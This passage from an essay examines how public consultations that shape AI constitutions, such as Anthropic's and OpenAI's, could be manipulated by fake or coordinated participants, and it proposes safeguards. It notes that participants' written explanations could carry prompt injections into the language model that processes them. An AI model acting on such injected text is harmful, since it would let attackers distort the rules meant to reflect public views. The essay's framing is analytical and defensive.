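The two constitutions shared only about half of their concepts, yet the scores were nearly identical. If swapping one constitution for the other hardly changes the scores, changing one principle would not change them either. The clearest difference was in a test of social bias, where the public's model did better in all nine categories, including disability. None of the tests measured whether a model follows a given principle, a gap that Huang and colleagues say future work should fill.

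### OpenAI keeps the last word

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input in future. It later published a fuller account of its approach in *Collective alignment* (2025).

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They did not propose rules. OpenAI showed each of them between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain why. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.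 (The 80% may flatter the Spec, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.)

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. In the other, an AI model found the disagreements, drafted changes and tested them. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept a change to the rules that rank highest in the Spec. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

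Fake participants in this exercise could not have raised a new subject, because OpenAI chose the prompts. But the process looked for disagreements with the Spec, and a coordinated group could have created one by ranking the answers to a particular prompt in an unusual order. One version of the automated method examined a single prompt at a time, so targeting one prompt might have been enough to generate a proposal. A language model also processed the participants' explanations, which could have contained prompt injections, an attack that Gudiño and colleagues tested on consensus statements. Both weaknesses are inferences from the design. OpenAI's account describes no checks for bots or duplicate participants and no tests with hostile text.

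Any such proposal would still have needed staff approval. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* named collective alignment as one way the company collects public feedback. The next major revision came in October, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. It is unclear whether public input shaped that version. OpenAI says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

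Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version broadly similar to the old one but regretted that OpenAI had played down guidance such as "love humanity". OpenAI could make this change without a public vote. Someone using AI-generated participants to get that guidance removed would have had to get them into a consultation and then hope that OpenAI's staff agreed with them.

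### Who writes Claude's constitution now

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a long explanation of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, so a one-line Polis statement would need far more rewriting to fit into it than it did in 2023. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic asked experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback and treats the text as unfinished.

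A process like this has no sample of the public and no vote, so fake participants have nothing to join. Their operator would have to win over the staff or the experts instead. But outsiders have no guaranteed influence. Lawfare says it is not yet clear whether people who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

### What is worth capturing

These exercises are poor targets at present, which is a good reason not to worry much about the ones held so far. An operator who spent months getting accounts onto a survey panel would, at best, contribute a suggestion that staff could discard. The same effort might achieve more in a consultation where officials have promised to act on the result.

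This argument is less comfortable for the companies, because staff who can discard a fake suggestion can also discard a genuine one. If a company responded by promising to adopt whatever the public agreed on, it would give attackers more reason to manipulate the public's vote. Staff review also protects mainly against additions. If fake participants vote down a principle on privacy, it won't be among the proposals that staff review.

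Manipulation could also do harm without changing any principles. Huang and colleagues base their case on procedural fairness, the idea that people may accept rules they dislike if everyone had an equal say in making them. Someone who votes forty times breaks that condition whatever the result. If a company discovered forty fake participants a year later, it might be able to show that they had made no difference, but opponents would still have a good reason to stop accepting the rules.

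A dishonest AI company could also fabricate public support, even without fake accounts, because it recruits the participants, chooses the prompts or opening statements, and edits the outcome. There is no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI did this, and both published their participants' responses, so outsiders can check at least part of the process. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the many separate judgements of paid raters, on which other training methods rely.

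Companies could avoid the problem of AI-generated participants by consulting nobody, but that also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a policy brief on the 2023 experiment, acknowledges that a small number of developers set AI models' values and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls public input crucial because AI will shape how people work and communicate on a huge scale.

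The experiment gives that view some practical support. Participants put more weight on accessibility than Anthropic's staff had, and the resulting model showed less bias, particularly about disability. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they can't be certain which principles made the difference.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could extend public input to decisions that depend on confidential company information. That would be useful, but people would be even less able to check what their representatives had been told and why they voted as they did.

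### No known attack

There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to manipulate one of these exercises. The closest case is the spam in the 2023 pilots, which probably came from people who wanted to finish a survey quickly and collect the reward, and who had no reason to care what the constitution said.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because neither company describes a search for coordinated accounts. An analyst could still do one, since the votes from the 2023 experiment and the responses to OpenAI's survey are both public. They could start by finding out why the 2023 data contains more participants than the paper reports.

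A company running another exercise could publish how many votes would have removed each principle, as in the table above. Readers would then see that some principles had overwhelming support and others depended on two or three people.

It could also hold a second vote with a fresh sample from a different source. Suppose 300 new people voted on all 75 principles and the 25 statements that had most narrowly missed inclusion. At the usual speed on Polis, each person would need about 15 minutes. Every statement would get 300 votes instead of about 139, so removing one with a score of 0.90 would take 27 fakes in the smaller group instead of 13. Including the near misses matters most, because a principle that fakes had narrowly voted down could then return. An operator would also have to get accounts into two separately recruited samples, and the second might not be announced until the first vote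 was over.
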